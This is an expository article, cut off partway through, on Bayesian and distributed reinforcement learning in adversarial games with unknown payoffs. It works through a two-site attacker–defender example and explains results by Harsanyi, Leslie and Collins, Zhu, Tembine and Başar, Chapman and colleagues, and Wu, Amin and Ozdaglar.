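# Bayesian and distributed reinforcement learning in adversarial games with unknown payoffs

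## Games in which neither the payoffs nor the opponent is known

In an adversarial game, two or more decision-makers interact and at least one of them profits from another's loss, as with coast guards and smugglers or network administrators and intruders. Game theory usually assumes that every player knows what each outcome is worth to each participant, but real defenders often know much less. A port authority may have only a rough idea of how much damage a strike on a particular terminal would do and no idea how its adversary picks targets, so it has to learn both while under attack.

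Researchers use two families of methods for this problem. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. A reinforcement learner works by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of each action's payoff and favouring actions with higher estimates, often without any explicit hypothesis about what produces the payoffs. Many systems combine the two. In distributed versions, several agents learn at once, each from its own observations, and may exchange messages.

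The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) notes that game theory by default assumes every agent has full knowledge of the game, while agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning typically do not know even their own reward function.

### The two-site game

In this section's running example, an attacker strikes one of two sites, A or B, in each round, while a defender simultaneously chooses one to guard. The defender loses nothing if the attacker strikes the guarded site and 2 if the attacker strikes B unguarded. If the attacker strikes A unguarded, the defender loses either 5 or nothing, drawn independently each round. The probability of losing 5 is fixed for the whole game at either 0.8 or 0.2, and the defender initially considers the two equally likely. The mean loss from an unguarded strike on A, denoted $v$, is therefore either 4 or 1.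 After each round, the defender sees which site the attacker struck and the size of the loss. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

| Defender's mean loss | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | 2 |
| Defender guards B | $v$ (4 or 1) | 0 |

The attacker and the defender are the *players*, or agents. Guarding A is an *action*, and the number a player receives at the end of a round is its *payoff*, or reward. The defender's payoff is the negative of its loss. The chance of losing 5 is a *payoff parameter*, an unknown quantity that determines how much each combination of actions is worth. A *strategy*, which reinforcement learners call a policy, is a rule for choosing actions. A player with a pure strategy always chooses the same action, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities.

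A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the other players will do. Suppose the attacker strikes A with probability $q$. The defender then loses $2(1-q)$ on average by guarding A and $qv$ by guarding B, so guarding A is better whenever $q$ exceeds $2/(v+2)$. That threshold is 1/3 if $v$ is 4 and 2/3 if $v$ is 1. Against an attacker who splits its strikes evenly, the defender should therefore guard A if $v$ is 4 and B if $v$ is 1, so knowing $q$ is not enough to determine the best response.

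A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players can randomize over their actions. The two-site game has no equilibrium in pure strategies because the attacker would target whichever site was undefended, the defender would move to cover it, and the attacker would then switch to the other site.

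The game is also *zero-sum*, since one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games a player can look for its *minimax strategy*, the one with the best guaranteed result whatever the opponent does. That result is the *minimax value*. Let the defender guard A with probability $p$. A strike on A finds it open with probability $1-p$ and costs $(1-p)v$ on average; a strike on B costs $2p$. The worst case is the larger of the two. Raising $p$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest where they meet:

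$$(1-p)\,v = 2p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{v}{v+2}, \qquad \text{expected loss} = \frac{2v}{v+2}.$$

If $v$ is 4, the defender guards A two-thirds of the time and loses 4/3 per round. If $v$ is 1, it guards A one-third of the time and loses 2/3. A defender who plays for $v=1$ when $v$ is actually 4 leaves A open two-thirds of the time and can lose 8/3 per round, twice the loss under the correct strategy. The opposite mistake also doubles the worst-case loss, from 2/3 to 4/3, because the attacker can attack B instead.

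The same calculation for the attacker gives a minimax strategy of striking A with probability $2/(v+2)$. The attacker strikes A *less* often when A is worth more, because the defender is more likely to be there.

Minimax play is safe, but it can do much worse than the best response to a particular opponent. If the attacker strikes B every time, a defender who guards A two-thirds of the time loses an average of 4/3 per round, while one who always guards B loses nothing. Albrecht and colleagues describe the same effect in a simulated soccer game, where a learner based on minimax play acquired a generally robust strategy, but a plain reinforcement learner did better against a hand-built opponent with exploitable weaknesses. Most of the interest in modelling opponents comes from this difference in performance.

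In a *repeated game* the players face the same table of payoffs many times, and a strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far. A *stochastic game*, or Markov game, adds a state that changes over time. The joint actions determine both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The two-site game is a repeated game with a single state. It would become a stochastic game if, say, a hit on A damaged the site and made it worth less the next day.

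### Harsanyi's types

Players who are unsure of each other's payoffs face an infinite regress. The defender's best choice depends on what it thinks the attacker wants, on what it thinks the attacker thinks the defender wants, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory and proposed a way around it.

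Harsanyi combines everything a player privately knows, about payoffs and about the other players, into a single item called the player's *type*. Before play begins, an imaginary lottery draws a type for every player. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the lottery's probabilities, which are called the *prior*. The players therefore know all the rules of this enlarged game, including the lottery, but not one another's types, just as card players know the rules but not one another's hands. In Harsanyi's terms, a game of incomplete information has become one of complete but imperfect information, so ordinary equilibrium analysis applies. A strategy in this *Bayesian game* specifies an action, or a mixture of actions, for every type the player might have.

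Harsanyi's construction can also represent other kinds of uncertainty as uncertainty about payoffs. For example, if a player is unsure which actions its opponent has available, the model treats an unavailable action as an available one with a payoff so bad that nobody would choose it. The basic model also requires players to share a prior, which is a demanding assumption. Harsanyi separately treats the case where players' private probabilities could not all have come from one common lottery.

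In the two-site game, the defender's expected loss depends on which players know $v$. Suppose neither player knows $v$ and they play only once. Harsanyi eliminates a parameter that nobody knows by replacing payoffs with their averages. The mean of 4 and 1 is 2.5, so the defender guards A with probability 5/9 and expects to lose 10/9. If only the attacker knows $v$, the defender must choose a single $p$ against two attacker types. Its best choice is 2/3, with an expected loss of 4/3. The low-value type always strikes B, and the high-value type strikes A with probability 2/3. If both players knew $v$, the defender's loss would average 1 over the two cases.

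In a one-round game, players can average over a parameter that none of them knows without doing any worse. Over many rounds, each loss provides some evidence about the parameter, and a good defender will want to use it.

### Four formulas

*Bayes' rule* turns a prior into a *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $d$:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

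Suppose the defender guards B, the attacker hits A, and the loss is 5. If the choice of target carries no information about $v$, the probability that A is the high-value kind rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second loss of 5 would raise it to 16/17, about 0.94, while a harmless hit instead would return it to 0.5. The same rule applies to *opponent models*, which are hypotheses about how another player chooses actions after each history. Later authors often call these types too if they come from a fixed list, although a type in Harsanyi's sense describes what a player knows and wants rather than what it does.

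*Q-learning* is the standard reinforcement-learning rule for estimating the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the learner updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. For a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, Q-learning converges to the optimal strategy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and decreases $\alpha$ at a suitable rate. Q-learning does not require a model of the payoffs or of other players.

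*Fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, takes the reverse approach. It needs the payoffs and learns only the opponent. The player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, $C(a_j)$, treats the frequencies as a mixed strategy,

$$\hat\pi_j(a_j) = \frac{C(a_j)}{\sum_{a'_j} C(a'_j)},$$

and plays a best response to it. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, if both players do this, their frequencies of play converge to an equilibrium. In any single round, though, each player is still choosing one definite action, and an opponent who works out the rule can predict it.

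*Regret* is a yardstick for learners. It measures the total shortfall against a stated benchmark, most commonly the best single action in hindsight. For player $i$ over $z$ rounds, with $R_i$ its payoff and $a_{-i}^e$ the others' actions in round $e$,

$$\text{Regret}_i^z = \max_{a_i} \sum_{e=1}^{z}\left[R_i(a_i, a_{-i}^e) - R_i(a^e)\right].$$

Over ten rounds, an attacker strikes A six times and B four times, and the defender loses 14 from two hits of 5 on A and two of 2 on B. The defender would have lost 8 by guarding A throughout and at least 10 by guarding B, since two of the strikes on A are known to have done damage. The defender's regret is therefore 14 minus 8, or 6. If both players in a zero-sum game drive their average regret to zero, the overall record of their play approaches the set of minimax solutions. But Albrecht and colleagues point out that the regret formula holds the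 opponent's past actions fixed. An attacker facing a permanent guard on A would probably have moved to B, where ten strikes would have raised the defender's loss to 20.

### How the two unknowns interact

It is hard to learn the payoffs first and the opponent afterwards, or to learn them separately in parallel, because what the defender observes depends on both players' actions. Damage at A gives the defender information only in rounds when the attacker strikes A and the guard is at B. If both players use their minimax strategies, this happens in one round out of nine when $v$ is 4 and in four out of nine when $v$ is 1, so the evidence comes more slowly when A is worth more. A defender who settles on guarding A every time gets no such evidence and may never learn A's value, a problem that has its own literature.

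The usual remedy is exploration. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning*, a survey by Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), explains that always choosing the action that currently looks best tends to be short-sighted, because early payoff estimates may be poor, so a learner needs to make some experimental moves. These moves are riskier against an adversary, because leaving A open to learn about it also exposes it to an attacker who may have noticed the habit.

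The opponent is usually learning too, which makes the data *non-stationary*, meaning that the process that generates them changes over time. Suppose $v$ is 4 and the attacker has been striking A one-third of the time. The defender then loses an average of 4/3 per round by guarding B. If the attacker doubles its rate of strikes on A, that loss rises to 8/3, although nothing about either site has changed. A Q-learner that tracks only its own actions and losses will average its losses over the two periods, and the result will be wrong for both. Albrecht and colleagues say that the conditions that make such learning converge for a single agent are usually not enough with several agents. They also say that the known convergence proofs cover only restricted kinds of game (for some combinations of assumptions there are impossibility results).

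The defender can reduce part of this problem by recording each loss under the *pair* of actions that produced it. Its estimate of $v$ then does not depend on how often the attacker strikes A. This works only because the defender sees the target. Li and colleagues also describe a harder setting, *individual feedback*, in which a player sees only its own actions and payoffs. There, a defender who guards B and loses nothing could not tell whether the attacker struck B or struck A and by chance caused no loss.

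Probing can change an opponent's behavior as well as reveal it. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a player who cooperates until the other side first defects and then never cooperates again. A single defection would distinguish this player from an unconditional cooperator, but it would also end this player's cooperation for good.

Even the attacker's choice of target can be evidence about the payoffs, but what the defender should infer from it depends on the opponent model. Suppose the attacker knows $v$ and first strikes A, which is guarded, so the defender observes no damage. If the attacker assumes that the defender also knows $v$, and plays its own minimax strategy, it strikes A one-third of the time when A is valuable and two-thirds of the time when it is not. The defender's probability that A is valuable should then fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If the attacker instead plays the equilibrium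 of the one-round game in which only it knows $v$, it never strikes A when A's value is low, so the probability should rise to 1. If the attacker picks targets without regard to $v$, the probability should stay at 1/2.

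## Estimating payoffs by averaging while adjusting strategy

Suppose the defender of the two sites sees only its own choice and its own loss, not where the attacker struck. It also has no list of possible values for A and no model of the attacker. It can still keep a running average of the loss from each of its actions and shift its mixed strategy toward the action with the lower average. The attacker can likewise average its gains and shift toward the action with the higher average. Neither player needs to communicate with the other or know that it has an opponent.

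*Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (Zhu, Tembine and Başar, 2010) develops a family of such methods called CODIPAS-RL (combined fully distributed payoff and strategy reinforcement learning). "Combined" means that each player simultaneously learns the payoffs of its actions and the probabilities with which to play them. The payoffs also depend on a hidden state, but this state is redrawn at random each round regardless of what the players do, so it amounts to noise, like the random damage at A.

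### Two coupled recursions

Let $x_t(a)$ be the probability with which a player chooses action $a$ in round $t$, $\hat u_t(a)$ its estimate of that action's payoff, and $U_t$ the payoff it actually receives. In the soft-max version, the player updates both after every round:

$$\hat u_{t+1}(a) = \hat u_t(a) + \frac{\mu_t}{x_t(a)}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}\left[U_t - \hat u_t(a)\right]$$

$$x_{t+1}(a) = (1-\lambda_t)\,x_t(a) + \lambda_t\,\frac{e^{\hat u_t(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\hat u_t(a')/\tau}}$$

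The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a_t=a\}$ equals 1 for the action just played and 0 for the others, so only the played action's estimate changes. The fraction in the second line is the *soft-max*, which gives every action some probability and gives more to actions with higher estimates. When the temperature $\tau$ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the action with the highest estimate, while at a high temperature all actions are nearly equally likely.

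Suppose the defender estimates its payoff at −1 for guarding A and −2 for guarding B, guards each half the time, and uses $\tau = 1$ and step sizes of 0.1. It guards B and loses 5. The estimate for B moves a fifth of the way (0.1 divided by 0.5) from −2 to −5, which takes it to −2.6. The soft-max of the old estimates gives guarding A a probability of 0.73, so the defender's probability of guarding A moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0.73, which takes it to about 0.523.

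The division by $x_t(a)$ compensates for some actions being played less often than others. A defender who guards B in one round out of ten updates B's estimate only in those rounds, but each update is ten times as large, so on average all the estimates move at the same pace. The larger updates also make the estimates less stable. If $x_t(a)$ is smaller than $\mu_t$, the estimate overshoots the payoff just received. The division is not essential. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, prove that an earlier algorithm of the same kind converges without it.

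### Why the payoff estimates must move faster

The step sizes have to satisfy

$$\sum_t \lambda_t = \sum_t \mu_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \lambda_t^2 < \infty,\quad \sum_t \mu_t^2 < \infty, \qquad \frac{\lambda_t}{\mu_t} \to 0.$$

The infinite sums of the step sizes let a learner move as far as it needs to from a bad starting point, while the finite sums of their squares ensure that the accumulated noise eventually dies down. The choices $\lambda_t = 1/(t+1)$ and $\mu_t = 1/(t+1)^{0.6}$ meet all the conditions, and after 10,000 rounds the payoff step $\mu_t$ is about forty times the strategy step $\lambda_t$.

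The condition on the ratio deals with the non-stationary data that a learning opponent produces. If the attacker's strategy changes as fast as the defender's estimates, the defender averages over strategies that the attacker has already abandoned. In two-timescale learning, the strategies keep changing, but ever more slowly relative to the estimates, so the estimates catch up. Leslie and Collins prove that the gap between each estimate and the action's true expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy goes to zero with probability 1. *Multiple-timescales learning in games* (Leslie, 2025) presents this approach as a way to avoid repeatedly freezing all players' strategies, playing long enough to get good averages, and adjusting a little, which would require deciding how long is enough.

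This condition applies to both players, but the defender controls only its own steps. If the attacker keeps changing targets at a steady pace, the defender's shrinking steps will eventually become too small to keep up.

### From noisy play to a differential equation

Each round's update has an average part, which depends only on the current strategies and estimates, and a random part with mean zero. If $\theta$ stands for everything that is being learned, the process has the form

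$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda_t\left[F(\theta_t) + \text{noise}\right].$$

Apart from the noise, this is a numerical solution of the differential equation $d\theta/dt = F(\theta)$ with steps of length $\lambda_t$. As the steps shrink, each unit of time in the equation covers more rounds. With $\lambda_t = 1/t$, a unit lasts about 1,700 rounds if it begins at round 1,000 and about 170,000 if it begins at round 100,000. The noise within each unit increasingly cancels, and over any fixed length of time the random path follows a solution of the equation more and more closely.

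With two timescales the equation becomes simpler still. The fast estimates can be replaced by the true expected payoffs, which leaves, for each player,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \text{soft-max response to the opponent's current strategy} - x.$$

The same equation governs a smoothed form of fictitious play, in which players know the payoffs, watch each other's actions and respond with soft-max probabilities. So in the long run, learners who don't know the payoffs and can't see the other players' actions behave like players who do know and see them. If every solution of the equation leads to the same set of points, the learners reach that set with probability 1. Leslie and Collins show that this happens in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players receive the same reward.

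The limit is a *Nash distribution*, in which each player's strategy is a soft-max response to the other's, and it is close but not identical to a Nash equilibrium. At the minimax solution of the two-site game, guarding A and guarding B have the same expected payoff, so payoff estimates alone give the defender no reason to guard A two-thirds of the time rather than half. The soft-max needs a small difference in payoffs to give the two sites different probabilities. When $v$ is 4 and $\tau$ is 1, the defender guards A with probability 0.69 and the attacker strikes A with probability 0.47, compared with minimax values of 2/3 and 1/3. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 changes these probabilities to 0.68 and 0.35.

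The equation can also show when learners will fail to converge. In a three-player version of matching pennies and in Shapley's variant of rock–paper–scissors, the only rest point is unstable for some soft-max settings, so the learners almost surely never settle there. Leslie and Collins get convergence in both games by letting each player learn at a different speed. None of these theorems gives the number of rounds needed to converge. Leslie describes the convergence rate of two-timescales methods as a conspicuous gap and reports that results on it are only now appearing.

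### Actions that never return

The simplest rule in the family skips the estimates and feeds each payoff straight into the strategy:

$$x_{t+1}(a) = x_t(a) + \lambda_t U_t\left[\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\} - x_t(a)\right].$$

Payoffs must not be negative here, so let the defender add 5 to each of its own. It then receives 5 for no loss, 3 for a loss of 2 and 0 for a loss of 5. The corresponding differential equation is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage over the player's average payoff:

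$$\frac{dx(a)}{dt} = x(a)\left[u(a) - \bar u\right].$$

Because of the factor $x(a)$ in front, an action with probability zero stays at zero, however good it would be. If a defender guards A every time, the attacker learns to strike B every time, and then neither strategy changes. The defender loses 2 per round but would lose nothing by guarding B, so this rest point is not an equilibrium.

Zhu and colleagues note that if every action starts with positive probability, any path of the differential equation that ends on the boundary ends at an equilibrium. The actual process takes steps of finite size and can still get stuck away from equilibrium. Suppose $\lambda_t = 1/(t+5)$. A defender who guards A receives at least 3, so over an unbroken run of guarding A, its probability of guarding B falls at least as fast as $1/t^3$, up to a constant. Those probabilities have a finite sum, so there is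 a positive chance that the run never breaks, even while the attacker is learning to hit B. Leslie and Collins attribute the problem to the noise coming from the players' own randomizing. A player near a pure strategy hardly randomizes, so there is little noise left to move it away.

One fix is to perturb the choice, playing action $a$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)x(a) + \varepsilon/k$ when there are $k$ actions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the defender guards B at least once in twenty rounds on average. The soft-max needs no such perturbation because it never assigns a probability of zero. Zhu and colleagues also define an "imitative" soft-max that multiplies each weight by the action's current probability, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. Both perturbation and the ordinary soft-max leave a small permanent error in the strategy, which shrinks as $\varepsilon$ or $\tau$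 does.

### Attackers and defenders who learn differently

An intruder and a network administrator may use different learning rules. Zhu and colleagues show that a player using the soft-max rule and one using the simplest rule will almost surely reach an approximate pair of minimax strategies if one player's strategy moves much faster than the other's and both start in the interior. The two-site game suggests why. A slow defender faces an attacker who has, in effect, already responded to its current strategy, so its loss is close to the worst case for that strategy, the larger of $(1-p)v$ and $2p$. As the defender moves toward lower losses, it therefore moves toward the minimax strategy.

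They test this on an intrusion-detection game with average payoffs

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and independent noise between −1 and 1 on each entry. The paper labels the players inconsistently, but the numbers make most sense if the defender picks the row, defending or not, and the intruder picks the column, attacking or not. In equilibrium the row player mixes 0.4 to 0.6, the column player mixes 0.2 to 0.8, and the value is 2.6. When both players used soft-max learning with $\tau = 1/20$, the row player's two estimates stood at 2.589 and 2.607 after 8,000 rounds, and play had roughly settled after 6,000. With a soft-max attacker and a defender on the simplest rule, the strategies also converged. Six thousand rounds may be acceptable if a round is a network probe, but hardly if it is a strike on a port.

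Zhu, Tembine and Başar (2011), in *Distributed Strategic Learning with Application to Network Security*, extended the scheme to games that are not zero-sum and to players who are sometimes inactive. An administrator chooses high or low protection, and an intruder, when present, chooses a strong or a weak attack. In equilibrium, the administrator chooses high protection half the time and the intruder attacks strongly one-third of the time. When both used a replicator-type rule, their strategies never settled, and only the averages over time approached the equilibrium. This protects the network poorly, because an attacker who notices the swings can time its attacks to them. When both used the soft-max with $\tau = 1/50$, the probabilities of high protection and a strong attack settled at 0.528 and 0.333. A pair with one player on each rule settled at the same values, and players who mixed the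 two rules equally came slightly closer to the equilibrium, at 0.515 and 0.333. These results come from simulations in which each player has two actions and keeps to its assigned rule.

### Learning the payoff of each pair of actions

If players can see each other's actions, they can record payoffs separately for each combination of actions, as the defender did earlier. *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games* (Chapman, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) takes this approach. Each player keeps a Q-learning estimate of the payoff for every joint action, so the estimates don't have to be adjusted as opponents change strategy. The player uses these estimates in a rule for responding to what the others have recently done.

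Every joint action must then be sampled infinitely often, which is difficult because players who explore independently cannot arrange to try a particular combination together. If each of two players explores with probability $1/t$, a combination that needs both to explore has a probability of order $1/t^2$. These probabilities sum to a finite value, so the combination may stop occurring. Chapman and colleagues instead let each of $N$ players explore at a rate proportional to $t^{-1/N}$. The joint probability is then of order $1/t$, whose sum is infinite, and all the estimates converge to the true means.

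They combine these estimates with three response rules. In *adaptive play*, a relative of fictitious play, a player remembers the last $m$ rounds, draws a sample from them and plays a best response to the sample. In *better replies with inertia*, a player sometimes repeats its last action and otherwise switches to one that would have done better against its memory. For these two rules, they prove that the probability of playing a Nash equilibrium tends to 1 in potential games with noisy unknown rewards, leaving aside games with exact ties. In a *potential game*, whenever one player alone switches actions, a single function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Both rules need still slower exploration, at a rate of $t^{-1/(mN)}$, and adaptive play also needs a sample that is small relative to the memory. The main step of the proof is that after some finite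 time the estimates are accurate enough to rank the actions correctly, and from then on the players choose exactly as they would if they knew the rewards.

The two-site game is not a potential game, because every potential game has a pure equilibrium and this one has none. The result is therefore more useful for several patrols coordinating with one another than for a defender facing an attacker. Their third rule, *regret matching*, does apply to adversarial games. A player switches to another action with a probability proportional to how much more it would have earned by playing that action every time it played its current one. The long-run frequencies of play then approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. This set is broader than the set of Nash equilibria because the players' choices may depend on a common signal, such as the history of play.

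Chapman and colleagues tested the rules in a three-player game with one good equilibrium and one mediocre one, with noise larger than the differences in reward. After 800 rounds, 83% to 86% of actual play was at an equilibrium, and most of the rest was deliberate exploration. Two rival versions that quickly cut exploration reached equilibrium in about 92% and 96% of runs, but the remaining runs were stuck on wrong estimates and did not noticeably improve by round 2,500. Players who ignored one another's actions needed about 10,000 rounds to reach 97%.

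The method scales badly. Ten players with two actions each must learn the payoffs of 1,024 joint actions, and an exploration rate of $t^{-1/10}$ is still a quarter of its initial value after a million rounds. Chapman and colleagues reduce the amount of learning needed in games where each player's reward depends on only a few neighbours.

In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) also freeze strategies, but in stochastic games. Each agent keeps its strategy fixed for a batch of rounds, estimates the value of its actions given that it will keep exploring, and then moves part of the way toward the new estimates. With long enough batches, the agents converge to an equilibrium among exploring strategies if, from every starting point, some sequence of one-player improvements leads to such an equilibrium. The size of the partial move also affects which equilibrium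 they reach. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, smaller moves made cooperation more likely under some parameters and mutual defection more likely under others.

### What an average leaves out

The defender in the two-site game knew from the start that A's mean loss was either 4 or 1, but a running average doesn't use that knowledge. After one unguarded strike with a loss of 5, the estimated mean is 5, which the defender knows is impossible.

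An average also includes no measure of its own reliability, so the soft-max treats an estimate based on two rounds the same as an equal estimate based on two thousand. The step sizes shrink over time, but on a schedule the designer fixed before play began.

Exploration suffers for the same reason. The temperature or the perturbation rate determines how much the defender explores, regardless of what the defender still has to learn. If the defender happens to lose 5 on each of the first two trials of guarding B, the soft-max makes a third trial less likely, although the defender would learn the most from a third trial at that point. To work out what that trial is worth, the defender needs a probability for each possible value of A.

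## Bayesian beliefs about payoffs, coupled to changing strategies

A Bayesian defender starts with a probability for each possible payoff parameter. The two-site game has two possibilities, and each unguarded hit on A multiplies the odds of the high value by 4 if it does damage and by 1/4 if it doesn't. But the defender's belief determines its strategy, and its strategy determines how often such hits occur, so a proof about either has to cover both. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022) gives such a proof for players who all share one belief.

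### One public belief and many changing strategies

In their model, a finite number of players repeat a game whose payoffs depend on an unknown parameter $s$ from a finite set $S$. The true value $s^*$ is in the set, and the initial belief gives every member of the set a positive probability. In round $t$ the players use strategies $x_t$ and receive payoffs $y_t$, which have probability density $f_s(y \mid x)$ if the parameter is $s$. A public platform, such as a navigation app or an online market, collects the strategies and payoffs, updates a single belief $b_t$ by Bayes' rule, and broadcasts it to everyone:

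$$b_{t+1}(s) = \frac{b_t(s)\, f_s(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_{s'} b_t(s')\, f_{s'}(y_t \mid x_t)}.$$

The platform can also wait several rounds and then update its beliefs once, using the product of the likelihoods from those rounds. It often needs only totals. For example, it can learn about road conditions from the traffic and travel time on each road, without knowing each driver's route.

Each player $i$ then adjusts its strategy to the new belief and to the strategies now in use:

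$$x_{t+1,i} \in F_i(b_{t+1}, x_t).$$

The rule $F_i$ can be a best response, which maximizes the player's mean payoff $u_i^s$ averaged over the belief:

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(b, x_{-i}) = \arg\max_{x_i} \sum_s b(s)\, u_i^s(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

The players may all switch to their best responses at once, take turns, or each move only part of the way:

$$x_{t+1,i} = (1-\alpha_t)\,x_{t,i} + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{BR}_i(b_{t+1}, x_{t,-i}).$$

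Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2021) point out in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* that, in a game with finitely many actions, moving part of the way toward a best response with $\alpha_t = 1/t$ amounts to fictitious play with an updated belief about the payoffs.

The other main choice for $F_i$ is a no-regret rule. The player keeps a running score $z_i$, adds to it the slope of its expected payoff, and converts the score into a permitted strategy:

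$$z_{t+1,i} = z_{t,i} + \alpha_t \sum_s b_{t+1}(s)\,\frac{\partial u_i^s(x_t)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad x_{t+1,i} = \arg\max_{x_i}\left\{z_{t+1,i}\cdot x_i - h_i(x_i)\right\}.$$

The function $h_i$ is strongly convex and keeps the player from jumping to an extreme strategy. If $h_i(x_i) = \tfrac12\lVert x_i\rVert^2$, the new strategy is the permitted point closest to the score, so the player performs gradient ascent on the payoff it currently expects. The gradient can be inaccurate while the player's belief is wrong.

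### What beliefs and strategies converge to

Wu and colleagues make three assumptions about the strategy rule:

- If beliefs and strategies approach a limit, the rule's responses approach responses that it allows at that limit. (The technical term is upper hemicontinuity.)
- If the belief stayed fixed at any value, the strategies would converge to a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs averaged over that belief.
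- Each belief has either a single equilibrium or equilibria that lie at least some fixed distance apart, with a unique response near each of them.

The assumption about fixed beliefs is the most restrictive, because many learning rules cycle even when the players know the payoffs. Taking turns works in potential games, and the no-regret rule works in strictly concave games. Moving part of the way toward a best response works in zero-sum games where each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, such as the two-site game with mixed strategies. If both players of that game switched fully to their best responses at the same time, they would cycle between the sites indefinitely.

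Under these assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that beliefs and strategies converge with probability 1 to a fixed point $(\bar b, \bar x)$ where

$$\bar b(s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; f_s(\cdot \mid \bar x) = f_{s^*}(\cdot \mid \bar x), \qquad \text{and } \bar x \text{ is an equilibrium under } \bar b.$$

Every parameter that still has positive probability predicts the true distribution of payoffs for the strategies in use, so new data no longer change the belief. Given this belief, no player expects to gain by changing strategy. But the belief may be wrong about the payoffs of strategies that nobody uses.

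The averaging methods of Leslie and Collins needed payoff estimates to change faster than strategies. Bayesian updating does not require this, because it compares each payoff with the payoff expected under each parameter value, given the strategies that produced it. The belief can therefore change as often as the strategies do, or at increasingly long intervals.

The proof begins with the odds of a wrong parameter against the true one, $r_t = b_t(s)/b_t(s^*)$. Averaged over the payoffs that the true parameter generates, the next odds are

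$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}] = r_t \int f_{s^*}(y \mid x_t)\,\frac{f_s(y \mid x_t)}{f_{s^*}(y \mid x_t)}\,dy = r_t.$$

A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Suppose the true chance of damage at A is 0.2. An unguarded hit then multiplies the odds of the high value by 4 with probability 0.2 and by $\tfrac14$ with probability 0.8. The expected multiplier is $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times \tfrac14 = 1$, so the odds are a martingale. A martingale that never goes below zero converges with probability 1, so the belief converges however the players change their strategies.

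To show that the strategies also converge, Wu and colleagues compare the actual path with a hypothetical one. The two paths are identical up to some round $K$, after which the hypothetical players use the same strategy rule but keep their belief fixed at its limit $\bar b$. By assumption, the hypothetical path approaches an equilibrium. As $K$ increases, the actual beliefs after round $K$ get closer to $\bar b$, so the gap between the two paths over any fixed number of rounds shrinks to zero. The actual strategies therefore approach the same set of equilibria, and they cannot jump from one equilibrium to another because the equilibria are spaced apart.

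### How fast wrong parameters die out

Once the strategies have nearly settled, the payoffs behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, and the law of large numbers gives the speed of learning. For any parameter that predicts a different payoff distribution at $\bar x$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\log b_t(s) = -D\big(f_{s^*}(\cdot\mid\bar x)\,\|\,f_s(\cdot\mid\bar x)\big), \qquad D(P\,\|\,Q) = \int P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,dy.$$

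$D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average amount by which one round's data raise the log odds of the true parameter. The wrong parameter's probability therefore shrinks exponentially. If the wrong parameter rules out outcomes that occur at $\bar x$, its probability falls to exactly zero after finitely many rounds.

In the two-site game, an unguarded hit on A adds an average of $0.8\log 4 + 0.2\log\tfrac14 \approx 0.83$ to the log odds against the wrong value, and other rounds add nothing. Minimax play produces such a hit in one-ninth of rounds when $v$ is 4 and four-ninths when $v$ is 1, so the average gain per round is about 0.09 or 0.37, respectively. The odds against the wrong value therefore grow a thousandfold in about 75 rounds if $v$ is 4 and about 19 if $v$ is 1, although luck makes a large difference over so few rounds.

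### When the data cannot tell parameters apart

A parameter is *payoff-equivalent* to the true one at a given strategy profile if both predict the same distribution of payoffs there. Two parameters can be equivalent at one profile and easy to distinguish at another. If play settles at a profile where a wrong parameter is payoff-equivalent to the true one, the wrong parameter's probability stops falling. The result may be *incomplete learning*, in which the players' play fits all the data they have seen but is not an equilibrium of the true game.

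Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a *Cournot game*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Two firms with no production costs choose outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 3, and the price is

$$\text{price} = \alpha - \beta(x_1 + x_2) + \text{noise}.$$

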